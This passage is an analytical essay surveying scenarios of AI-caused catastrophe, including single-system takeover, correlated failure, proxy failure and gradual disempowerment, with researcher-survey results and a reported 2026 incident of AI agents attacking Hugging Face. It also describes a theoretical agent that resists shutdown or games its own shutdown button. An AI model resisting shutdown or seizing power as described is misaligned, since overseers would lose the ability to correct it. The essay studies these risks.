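People who worry about losing control of AI can support the same policy. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that resilience is more achievable than slowing AI development or solving alignment. Resilience could also make leaders more willing to act in an emergency. Officials who could stop a dangerous AI only by shutting down a country's largest data centres would hesitate much less if its hospitals and food suppliers could manage without those centres.

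Narayanan and Kapoor oppose extraordinary measures such as restricting which models companies can release, although they acknowledge in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. Kasirzadeh would combine the two approaches, with separate bodies that monitor each sector and share their findings, and central oversight of the most advanced AI. This seems safer for anyone unsure which future to expect, but it doesn't remove the danger of concentrating power.

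### Would people let it happen?

In the 2040 story, life gets worse for more than a decade and nobody manages to change course. Jedlička finds this implausible. In his August 2026 paper, he accuses Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, of technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own path and society has to adapt. He argues that both accounts assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while AI disrupts everything around it. But the people whose lives it disrupts can also influence whether companies build it, governments allow it and customers buy it.

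Workers have often resisted new technology. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Recently, unions in the creative industries have gone on strike for protection against AI. Jedlička points out that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising. He imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost theirs. He also expects the results to differ between countries. The European Union, for example, may cope better with job losses than the United States because it has stronger social protections.

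His main proposal builds on his point that people react to what they expect AI to become. He uses the term "social singularity" for when those expectations redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, which can happen before any technological singularity. A forecast of superintelligence could then turn out wrong because it frightened people into preventing it.

The objection that AI progress may be interrupted is weaker against Kasirzadeh than against Kulveit and colleagues. The explicit assumption of "no external disruptions" that Jedlička quotes comes from a different model, by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, in which AI improves itself. Kasirzadeh's perfect storm depends more on AI being widespread than on its continued improvement. If progress stopped in 2035, the insecure devices, fake videos and unemployment would remain. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe is more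 vulnerable to the objection because it requires AI that can replace people in most of their roles.

Jedlička also overstates his case when he writes that both accounts contain only feedback that makes the risks worse. Kasirzadeh includes temporary recoveries, and one of the open problems she lists is how to detect when corrective feedback can no longer contain a crisis. But he is right about her 2040 story, in which no correction succeeds.

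Resistance would not necessarily prevent a collapse. Riots are part of the perfect storm scenario, and sabotage could be the shock that triggers it. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that a gradual decline could continue for years before unrest interrupts it. He also warns that, because of survivorship bias, past success in correcting technological mistakes may be a poor guide to the future. His paper gives good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but it doesn't show that the more turbulent alternatives are safer.

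Opposition to a technology can do much more harm once people rely on it. When the Luddites broke power looms, weavers could still make cloth by hand. A movement that shut down the AI running a power grid in 2040 might cause the blackout it was trying to prevent.

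## Which scenarios researchers find likely

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how it had happened. Surveys about AI risk usually ask how likely a catastrophe is, and no survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated their question. Their survey is still the most direct evidence of which scenarios researchers find likely, although it predates ChatGPT by two years.

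### The 2020 survey

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett invited 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Most of those invited worked at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy. Many had chosen their careers because they already thought AI could be dangerous, so their answers are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

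Each respondent gave probabilities to five named scenarios and to "other".

| Option in the survey | What it covered | Closest scenario |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Single-system takeover |
| Part two of *What failure looks like* | Many AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically | Correlated failure |
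| Part one of *What failure looks like* | AI systems pursue easily measured goals and people permanently lose some influence, but neither scenario above occurs | Proxy failure |
| War | A war between people, which would not have been catastrophic without AI | None |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately misuses AI, outside such a war | None |
| Other | Anything else | Possibly gradual disempowerment or accumulative collapse |

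The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". Researchers rated single-system takeover no more likely than the other scenarios, even though it had received far more scrutiny.

Most respondents found some scenarios more likely than others, even though the medians were similar. Nearly two-thirds gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, which left at least 70% for the remaining options. For single-system takeover, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent.

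On average, answers about single-system takeover were 13 percentage points away from the mean. That is a little under half of the roughly 28 points it would have been if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option.

Respondents also had little confidence in their answers. Their median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 ("I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds on a fair die).

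According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, people who worked on government and policy were more worried about war and misuse, while technical researchers were more worried about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. The figures were roughly 10% and 15%, but Alexander read them off graphs he found hard to interpret.

He also reports that the respondents' median estimate for an AI catastrophe of any kind was about 10%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. Because the estimates vary so much, a researcher can give a scenario a larger share of the risk than another researcher does and still think it less likely. For example, a researcher who puts the total risk at 0.1% and gives single-system takeover 70% of it would think that scenario has a 0.07% chance of happening. One who is certain of a catastrophe but gives the scenario only 5% of the risk would think it has a 5% chance,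 about 70 times as high.

### Why the medians don't add up

The six medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%, although the options cover every possibility. Medians don't have to add up to 100%, because a median ignores how far the highest answers are from the middle. It can therefore hide strong beliefs held by a minority. For example, if three researchers each give 80% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the other two, the median for every scenario is 10%, and the three medians add up to only 30%.

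| | Single-system takeover | Correlated failure | Proxy failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Second researcher | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Third researcher | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Each of the three researchers is fairly sure what will happen, although the medians alone could give the impression that all three found every scenario unlikely.

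The same thing happened in the real survey, where the medians for the three AI takeover scenarios add up to no more than 37.5%, but the median respondent gave those three a combined 50%. A typical respondent's concern was therefore split evenly between misaligned AI taking control and everything else, including war and misuse.

The scenarios also overlap. For example, AI systems could spend ten years maximising profits and other poor measures of what people want, gradually weakening people's control. Then a war could break out, giving many of the systems an opportunity to turn against their owners. The survey's rules would exclude this case from part one of *What failure looks like* because part two also happened. Its figure for part one therefore measures how likely people are to lose influence through bad proxies without a more dramatic takeover as well, rather than how likely AI systems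 are to pursue bad proxies.

The wording may have affected other answers too. Bostrom's paperclip machine isn't hostile to people, so a respondent who read "hostile to humanity" literally might have put it under "other". Christiano's 2021 story, which begins with gamed measures and ends in violence, would have been just as hard to categorize.

"Other" had the highest median, at 20%, but this can't be read as support for gradual disempowerment or accumulative collapse. Kulveit and colleagues proposed the first of those scenarios, and Kasirzadeh the second, years after the survey. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, and several were variations on the named ones. Most of the rest had never been made public. The high median may partly reflect a reasonable suspicion that nobody had thought of the right scenario yet.

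### A smaller share for the lone superintelligence

Of the respondents, 69% said they had lowered their estimate for single-system takeover since their first year in the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett warned against taking this as evidence that respondents had rejected the argument for a sudden takeover. Respondents might still have found a fast takeoff plausible but come to expect that some other catastrophe would happen first.

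A scenario's share of the total risk can also shrink when researchers think of new scenarios, even if they consider the original one just as likely as before. Suppose someone joined the field in 2014 believing there was a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, and a lone superintelligence accounted for 8 percentage points of that, or 80% of the risk. By 2020 she has read about influence-seeking systems, proxy failure and AI-related wars, and has raised her total to 20%. If she still assigns 8 points to the lone superintelligence, its share has fallen to 40%.

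The respondents had also stayed in the field. Researchers who became convinced that there was nothing to worry about had probably left, as had some who concluded that nothing could be done. The 69% shows that concern had spread to more scenarios among those who remained, but it doesn't establish a loss of faith in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument.

### What machine-learning researchers worry about

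Much larger surveys cover people who build AI but don't necessarily work on its dangers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four waves of one such survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, but researchers answered the questions in December 2024.

According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who know most about how quickly the strongest models are improving, because those companies publish less than they used to.

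The median researcher estimated a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, up from 5% a year earlier. Because the question combined the two outcomes, we can't tell from the answers whether researchers expected people to be killed suddenly or to lose power gradually while living comfortably. A newspaper survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts also asked about extinction and permanent loss of control together. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at one Swedish university put the risk by 2050 at 60–80%. Others thought it was low, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to estimate it.

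AI Impacts asked researchers about particular dangers over the next 30 years. Portfolio reports that 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, and 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Around 70% felt the same about dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian control, and growing inequality. Only 46% had this level of concern about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

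This ranking, with AI takeover near the bottom, measures concern rather than the probability of existential catastrophe. A researcher can be certain that fake videos will spread, and very concerned about them, without thinking they could end civilisation. She can also think that a misaligned AI is unlikely but much worse. Researchers worry a lot about the harms that could lead to accumulative collapse, but we can't tell from their answers whether they expect those harms to combine and cause one.

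The figures are even lower when researchers are asked open-ended questions. Portfolio cites another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Researchers who named a different concern may still take existential risk seriously.

AI Impacts also asked researchers about an intelligence explosion in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The question was only about how fast AI will improve. A researcher who expects an explosion doesn't necessarily expect one project to pull decisively ahead, so the same answer could also fit correlated failure.

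Forecasts of an acceleration have been fairly cautious. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 survey in which experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave an 8–20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for software improvements. The survey predates the sharp rise in AI's contribution to research during 2026.

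### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tried to find out why experts disagree about the risks of AI. "P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Only about a tenth of the respondents were AI safety researchers, and most of these came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

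Respondents' opinions formed two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives to preserve itself and gain control. Of all respondents, 37% agreed that future AI systems would be tools without their own goals, and 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced systems would develop such drives.

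Many people don't fit neatly into either cluster. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently think that a danger is real and that others exaggerate it.

The division corresponds to one of the questions that separate the scenarios, whether any AI seizes power deliberately. Someone who expects AI to remain a tool has good reason to dismiss single-system takeover and correlated failure, but could still expect gradual disempowerment or accumulative collapse. Field didn't ask for the probability of each scenario, so he couldn't tell how many people hold that combination of views. At least one respondent seemed to hold it, complaining that people think of rogue AI and overlook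 "slow structural harms to society that accumulate".

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with research on AI safety. Some 63% of his respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and those who knew less about it were more likely to think that people could always turn AI off. The correlation was −0.30, so familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in that belief. The link could also arise because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it.

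A small experiment in the same survey gives his explanation little support. Each participant read one of four short articles, three of which warned about dangerous technology, and then answered the questions again, but opinions barely changed. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, though, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

### Newer surveys and what they ask

Several surveys since late 2025 divide AI risk into categories, but none of the categories closely matches the main scenarios. The largest survey is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* dates the study's three rounds to late 2025.

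The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*. Dangerous AI capabilities ranked first at 21.5%, followed by cyberattacks and AI-enabled weapons at 21%, concentration of power at 18% and an AI arms race at 16.6%.

These numbers are high partly because losses of more than $100 billion are enough to count as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina caused more damage than that. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) also reports that the researchers warn against adding the numbers together, because the categories overlap. For example, if criminals used an AI's exceptional hacking skills to black out a continent, the event could count both as a dangerous capability and as a cyberattack.

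"Dangerous capabilities" is also a poor stand-in for AI takeover. The category includes self-improvement, autonomy and persuasion, which could cause harm if an AI has the wrong goals, but also if a criminal misuses it or if it gives one government too much power.

When the experts picked their top three concerns from a list of 24, weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose them. Random picks would have given each concern about 12.5%, so the top choice received only about twice the share expected by chance. This suggests that experts in 2025 were as divided as the safety researchers had been in 2020, though the two groups were considering different lists.

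The Forecasting Research Institute runs another expert panel, whose results are easy to misread. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say in 2030 that a "rapid" progress scenario best matches reality. The institute first presented this as a simple probability, but changed the wording after a reader objected. Two experts could both answer 23% and mean different things. One might be certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", and therefore that most of the panel will reject it. Another might see a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will.

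In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed its attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Because the question combined the two outcomes, this figure doesn't show how likely respondents thought each one was. One of them put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

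The organisers also asked which risks deserved more resources. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, and on average respondents slightly favoured less work on takeover by misaligned AI. They may have answered this way because they thought too few people were working on human takeover, rather than because they thought it more likely. A commenter objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and circulated essays arguing for the option that won. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays.

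All these surveys took place before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 103 AI researchers that October. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 37.9% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years. Another 28.2% chose structural effects such as concentrated power, economic disruption and weaker institutions, and fewer chose misalignment.

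These results give limited support to the view that the gradual scenarios deserve more attention. Even in a random sample of 103 people, each figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the order of the first two could easily be due to chance. "Structural effects" also covers more than gradual disempowerment, and the ten-year limit leaves out slower catastrophes. The researchers chose the danger they considered most important, which may not be the most likely route to an existential catastrophe.

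Many of the surveyed researchers considered a fast takeoff possible. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26.2% thought AI could already improve itself with little human help. It also reports that 30.4% found it very plausible, and another 33.3% somewhat plausible, that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. However, Alliancy reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence would need a technological breakthrough. If so, a single-system takeover would be harder to predict from present trends.

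Cybernews doesn't seem to have questioned the same researchers before July, so its results can't show whether the Hugging Face attack changed their minds. Some might now worry more about many systems acting together. Others might have concluded that the agents were too clumsy to be a serious threat, or that OpenAI's poor security was the real problem.

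## Why the sudden single-system scenario is the best known

People can know a scenario well without believing it. After hearing an interview in which Garfinkel criticised the classic arguments, one listener wrote that their estimate of the chance of a takeoff lasting less than six months had fallen from about 50% immediately after reading *Superintelligence* to 10–30% before the interview and 5–20% after it. The listener presumably still remembered the scenario. Respondents to the 2020 survey did not favour single-system takeover over the other scenarios, so something other than a general belief that it is the most likely must explain its fame.

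### How famous is it?

No survey seems to have measured how many AI researchers recognise each scenario. The claim that the sudden single-system scenario is the best known rests mostly on what writers on AI risk say. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* calls abrupt catastrophe the conventional view, and Jedlička also describes sudden takeover as typical of conventional accounts.

These two sources are not fully independent, because Jedlička was analysing Kasirzadeh's paper. Kasirzadeh was introducing a rival scenario and needed something to contrast it with. Jedlička's list of conventional accounts also includes *AI 2027*, in which many AI systems take over together. The conventional view may therefore be AI takeover in general, with takeover by a single system as its most familiar form.

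The closest thing to a measurement comes from Field, who also asked respondents how well they knew certain ideas. While 47% said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, only 21% said the same of instrumental convergence. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) These questions measured familiarity with terms rather than scenarios, since someone can know the story of the paperclip machine without knowing the term for its behaviour.

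Field also asked what people most often get wrong about catastrophic AI risk. Of the ten answers he published, four mentioned AI turning on humanity, and one of these added "like many movies". Some researchers evidently assume that other people picture a rogue machine. But Field selected these answers from a larger set, so they don't show how common that assumption is.

Studies of the public have the same gap. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked people how likely AI was to overthrow the world's governments, or to cause a collapse, for example through famine after people lost control of automated food production. It described each outcome before asking about it, so the answers can't show which outcomes people already knew about.

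Research on the press doesn't fill the gap either. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) notes that several studies had found a sharp rise in news about AI, but that little of the research on news coverage had dealt with AI risks. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) sorted sentences from news stories by the kind of situation they described. After ChatGPT appeared, warnings made up a much larger share of the sentences, and journalists more often mentioned "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying what these were.

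### A book against blog posts

The most obvious explanation is that this scenario was described early and popularized by a book. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces its history. Yudkowsky founded an institute in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. In what he called his default scenario, the first AI to improve itself beyond human level would have the potential for almost absolute physical power over the world. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and collected the arguments in *Superintelligence* in 2014. The book attracted wide media coverage and praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Burden et al. think this publicity may have helped research and funding grow. They are right to be cautious, because neural networks were also progressing rapidly in those years, which would have drawn people to the subject anyway.

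The other scenarios had no comparable launch. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote in their 2021 survey that almost all of these scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Most had been described only in blog posts, without the detail of a book or the rigour of peer review.

*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) describes how the newer arguments departed from Bostrom's. Adamczewski reads *Superintelligence* as combining misalignment as the source of danger, a sudden jump in capability, and the conclusion that catastrophe is likely. Christiano and Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, dropped the sudden jump but kept misalignment. Other people worried about dangers that don't depend on misalignment, such as misuse, war between great powers, and competition that erodes what people value. Adamczewski found these arguments less detailed than Bostrom's,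 and he couldn't always tell which of them motivated people working on AI safety. He published his own account as an unfinished draft, with a warning about its flaws, because he was about to start a new job.

In his interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel argued that even the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny, given that they had motivated millions of dollars of donations and many career changes. This is consistent with the survey's remark that single-system takeover had received far more scrutiny than the rest, because a scenario can be the most closely examined and still not be examined enough for the decisions based on it. Adamczewski credits Garfinkel with many of his ideas, so their accounts support each other less than two independent histories would.

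The institutes and the book probably did more to make the single-system scenario well known than its early date did. Coming first can't fully explain it, because the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned against giving machines purposes that don't match what people intend in 1960, five years before Good described an intelligence explosion. Wiener's warning is close to the central idea of proxy failure, but Christiano's version came almost 60 years later. Hanson also proposed his alternative to a single winner during the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, so readers of that debate met both views together.

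### Premises that people can teach and attack

The argument for single-system takeover consists of a few separate premises, which makes it easy to teach and criticize. A lecturer can introduce the paperclip machine in a minute and ask students how to make it safe. Students might suggest asking for exactly one million paperclips and then a shutdown. Bostrom's answer, as Burden et al. describe it, is that the machine can never be completely sure it counted correctly, so it has a reason to keep counting and might turn the planet into equipment for checking the total. Students could then suggest telling the machine to stop once it is 99% sure, and look for problems with that.

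Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard 2010 textbook on AI gives a similar example, which they attribute to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. A machine that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. Engineering students may therefore learn about a lone machine with a badly chosen goal long before they hear of the Production Web, which is much harder to explain without discussing markets and regulation.

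Clear premises are probably not the main reason for the scenario's fame, however, because many people don't know them. Only about a fifth of Field's respondents were familiar with instrumental convergence. Even people who have read Bostrom's book disagree about what it assumes. Adamczewski considers the sudden jump essential, because the decisive advantage, the treacherous turn and the lack of a second try all depend on it. In an online discussion, one participant who had listened to the audiobook remembered it relying only on very fast progress once AI could do everything people can, not on a jump. Another recalled a single chapter on worlds with several powers and thought the rest was about one winner.

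Philosophers probably keep returning to the scenario because its premises are clear, but that doesn't explain why people who couldn't state any of them recognise the story.

### One machine and one event

*Superintelligence* describes many scenarios, but Clarke, Carlier and Schuett think that most people remember this one. They had named the scenario after the book in their survey and later decided that this was probably a mistake. Every scenario in the book had the same author and publicity, so their remark is useful evidence that something about this story makes it easy to remember. This is only their impression, though, and Bostrom may have given this scenario more space.

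Unlike gradual disempowerment, the sudden single-system scenario has one villain and one decisive moment. It also resembles much older stories. Burden et al. mention *Frankenstein* as an early expression of the fear that people's creations will turn against them.

The sudden version can stand out even in an article whose author doubts it. In *What could an AI-caused existential catastrophe actually look like?*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hilton (2022) began with the first nuclear test, in 1945, and pointed out that anyone who had tried to predict exactly how the nuclear danger would develop would almost certainly have been wrong. Much of the article discussed different ways AI might gain power, but it also included a short story about an AI that rapidly improves itself, in which "one day, every single person in the world suddenly dies".

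A reader complained that this sentence skipped all the important steps. Hilton replied in a comment that a sudden takeover is what we should expect if an AI improves itself that fast, and that any guess about the technology it used would probably be wrong. But he added that he thought slower scenarios were far more likely. He had included the sudden one because a significant fraction of people working on AI safety disagreed with him.

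A sudden story gives readers less to doubt than a slow one. Someone telling a slow story has to explain how AI systems get into factories, why governments allow it and why nobody reverses it. Each added step makes the whole story less likely and gives readers something else to object to. A sudden story leaves its steps out, although the AI would still need some way to kill everyone.

It is less clear that a vivid story is more persuasive. Field's reading experiment used four texts, including a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and a *Wired* article that didn't mention extinction. Readers judged a sober extract by Stuart Russell the most convincing. Field didn't test what they remembered a month later, which is what matters for how well known a scenario becomes.

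### A world with one agent in it

Kasirzadeh suggests in a footnote that discussions of sudden catastrophe grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting in an environment and receiving rewards. The usual model has one agent, and everything else, including people, is part of its environment. Someone who thinks about AI this way will naturally imagine a catastrophe involving a single agent. She offers this as a possible reason why researchers discuss existential and social risks separately, but it could also help explain why the single-system scenario is the best known.

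The history that Burden et al. give fits her suggestion. During the 2000s, researchers on AI safety mostly imagined an advanced AI as a rational agent that maximises expected value, and this let them state problems precisely. Soares and his colleagues, for example, considered an agent with a shutdown button and asked how much it should value being switched off:

- If it values shutdown less than carrying on, it resists.
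- If it values shutdown more, it tries to make people press the button.
- If its designers make it indifferent, it has a reason to gamble and get itself switched off whenever the gamble goes badly.

The last case is the least obvious. Suppose a gamble has a 10% chance of gaining 100 and a 90% chance of losing 50. Its expected value is −35. If the agent can replace the loss with a shutdown worth 0, the expected value rises to +10, and the agent takes the gamble.

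Researchers could work on this problem on paper, years before anyone had built such an agent. Modeling an entire economy of AI companies would have required many more assumptions. That probably helps explain why the single agent dominated the early literature. It explains less well why the scenario is still so well known, now that developers train language models largely to predict text and run them in thousands of copies.

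Kasirzadeh also notes that Bostrom, Ord and Yudkowsky often share an outlook associated with movements such as effective altruism and longtermism, which many people who study AI's social harms reject or consider irrelevant. Christiano and Critch published their alternatives on forums that the same community reads, so although a close community can keep a story in circulation, its outlook can't explain why the sudden scenario became better known than theirs.

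### Planning for the worst

Some AI researchers may concentrate on a lone superintelligence because it is the worst case, just as engineers design a dam for the worst flood they can reasonably expect. It would leave the least time to correct mistakes and might well kill everyone, whereas people might live comfortably through much of a gradual loss of influence. On this view, the scenario deserves its fame even if it is no more likely than the others.

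Hilton's exchange with his readers suggests that this is true of only some researchers. One reader complained that the effective altruism movement paid too much attention to the worst outcome and too little to the most plausible one. Hilton also wanted more work on plausible scenarios, but answered that some people plan for the worst case because they consider it the most likely.

The comparison with a dam is also limited, because a dam that withstands the largest flood will withstand smaller ones, but a method that keeps a superintelligence obedient to its owner wouldn't necessarily prevent gradual disempowerment, in which the AI systems may already be obedient. Single-system takeover is the worst case for speed and for the strength of the opponent, but not every other scenario is an easier version of it.

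### Books, videos and headlines

Popular media have kept the scenario well known. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, includes a fictional story about an AI company that makes a fateful decision. 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) introduces a video that retells the story for people new to the subject. The video's presenter, Aric Floyd, interviewed Soares for five hours and wrote that the book left him more worried.

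*New Video* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026) reports that an earlier video by the same team had by then passed 10 million views. That video was about *AI 2027*, so a well-told story with many AI systems can also find a large audience.

The popular argument isn't always about a single machine. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". This would apply equally to one system or a thousand, however quickly they took over. Listeners who picture a single machine may be adding that detail themselves.

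Public attention also comes and goes. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* says talk of extinction was everywhere a few years ago, when more than 30,000 people signed a letter asking for a pause in AI development. People then started using AI for work and children's parties, it says, and stopped talking about the end of the world, though Soares kept talking about it. By September 2026 people were discussing it again. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports an online panic after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, when millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction.

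The alarming part of that news was the numbers, often 10% or 20%. People can repeat a number like that without describing any scenario, and someone who hears it for the first time will probably imagine whatever AI catastrophe they already know from films. The press therefore helps explain why fear of AI persists, but the evidence that it favours one scenario over the others is much weaker.

### Might it simply be the best argument?

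All these explanations leave out the possibility that people know the scenario because the argument for it is good. The argument's level of detail is some evidence for this. Adamczewski found the newer arguments less detailed, and seven years later Jedlička still complains that the gradual scenarios include too little about how people would react. The timing also fits, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom had worked out most of the argument before the book made it famous.

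But a detailed argument isn't necessarily convincing. If researchers in 2020 had found this argument much stronger than the others, they would presumably have given the scenario a larger share of the risk. Fame can also lead to detail, because critics find gaps in a well-known argument and its defenders then have to fill them.

Agreement among the people who know an argument best is also poor evidence of its quality. Suppose 1,000 people hear a short version of an argument, 200 find it plausible enough to read a book about it, and 50 of those are convinced enough to make it their career. Nearly all 50 experts will accept the argument, although 800 of the original 1,000 didn't find it plausible enough to read further. The same would happen with a bad argument that appealed to a particular kind of person.

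Several of these explanations are probably partly true, and better evidence could show how much each contributes. In a survey, researchers could first describe how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, without being given suggested answers. They could then read short descriptions of the main scenarios and say which they recognised, where they first came across them and how likely they thought each was. The table lists further comparisons.

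| Explanation | Comparison that would test it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It had a head start and a book | Researchers who joined the field before and after detailed papers on the other scenarios appeared | The newer group recognises the other scenarios almost as well |
| Its premises are explicit | People who recognise the scenario and people who can state its premises | The two groups are mostly the same people |
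| It is easy to remember | What readers recall a month after reading equally long and detailed stories | They remember the lone machine best |
| It fits single-agent models | Specialists in reinforcement learning and in economics | The first group thinks of it first more often |
| Researchers plan for the worst | How likely they think it is and how often they discuss it | Many who discuss it most think it unlikely |
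| Books and the press repeat it | Recognition before and after a popular book | It rises more for this scenario than for the others |
| It is the best argument | Newcomers' ratings of the strongest case for each scenario | They find this case the most convincing |

Finding newcomers for the last test would be hard because almost everyone has seen a film about a machine that turns on its makers.

### What the fame costs, and what it brings

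The main drawback is that critics can refute the famous scenario and believe they have answered all the others. In 2024, one sceptic dismissed the danger of extinction on the grounds that a superintelligence would care about human values. If that is right, it rules out the paperclip machine but not accumulative collapse, which doesn't require a superintelligence. Thorstad's objections to an intelligence explosion are similarly limited, since AI systems could take over people's work without one.

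Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, and that single-system takeover accounts for 15% of that risk. If a critic then proves this scenario impossible, the total risk falls to about 8.5%. A person who knew of no other scenario would reasonably conclude that the risk had fallen to zero.

People who expect a sudden superintelligence can make a related mistake and dismiss the clumsy agents that attacked Hugging Face, although the incident was a fair warning about large numbers of similar systems. Advocates who always start with the intelligence explosion may also fail to persuade people who find it implausible but would have taken proxy failure or a war seriously.

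The scenario also helped AI safety research by bringing in people, and probably money, when the field had very little of either. Many of those people went on to work on different problems. Garfinkel has doubts about the classic arguments, but he supports the continued growth of AI safety research and considers AI one of the best subjects a person can work on.

The scenario's fame also gave critics a specific argument to respond to. Adamczewski could list the newer arguments by asking which parts of Bostrom's remained without the sudden jump. That would have been difficult if everyone had held a slightly different, unwritten view. Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, still introduce their own scenarios by contrasting them with a sudden takeover. This saves explanation, but it encourages readers to think that speed is the main difference, when it may matter more whether any AI has to seize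 power.

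## Which scenarios current research addresses

Researchers' motives are a poor guide to which scenarios their work would prevent. One engineer might train a chatbot to admit its mistakes because she fears a deceptive superintelligence, while her colleague does the same work because customers dislike false answers. If the training succeeds, it makes the same scenarios less likely in both cases.

A better test is to ask which scenarios would become less likely if a line of research succeeded completely and every developer used the results. The table applies this test to seven lines of research. "Strongly" means success would remove something the scenario depends on. "Somewhat" means success would prevent one of several ways the scenario could happen, or would help only if people acted on what they learned. "Little" means the scenario could unfold much as before.

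| Line of research | What complete success would mean | Single-system takeover | Correlated failure | Proxy failure | Gradual disempowerment | Accumulative collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training and auditing | Every model has the goals its developer intended | Strongly | Strongly | Somewhat | Little | Little |
| Interpretability | Researchers can read a model's goals from its weights | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Little | Little |
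| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Developers know what a model can do before they release it | Somewhat | Somewhat | Little | Little | Somewhat |
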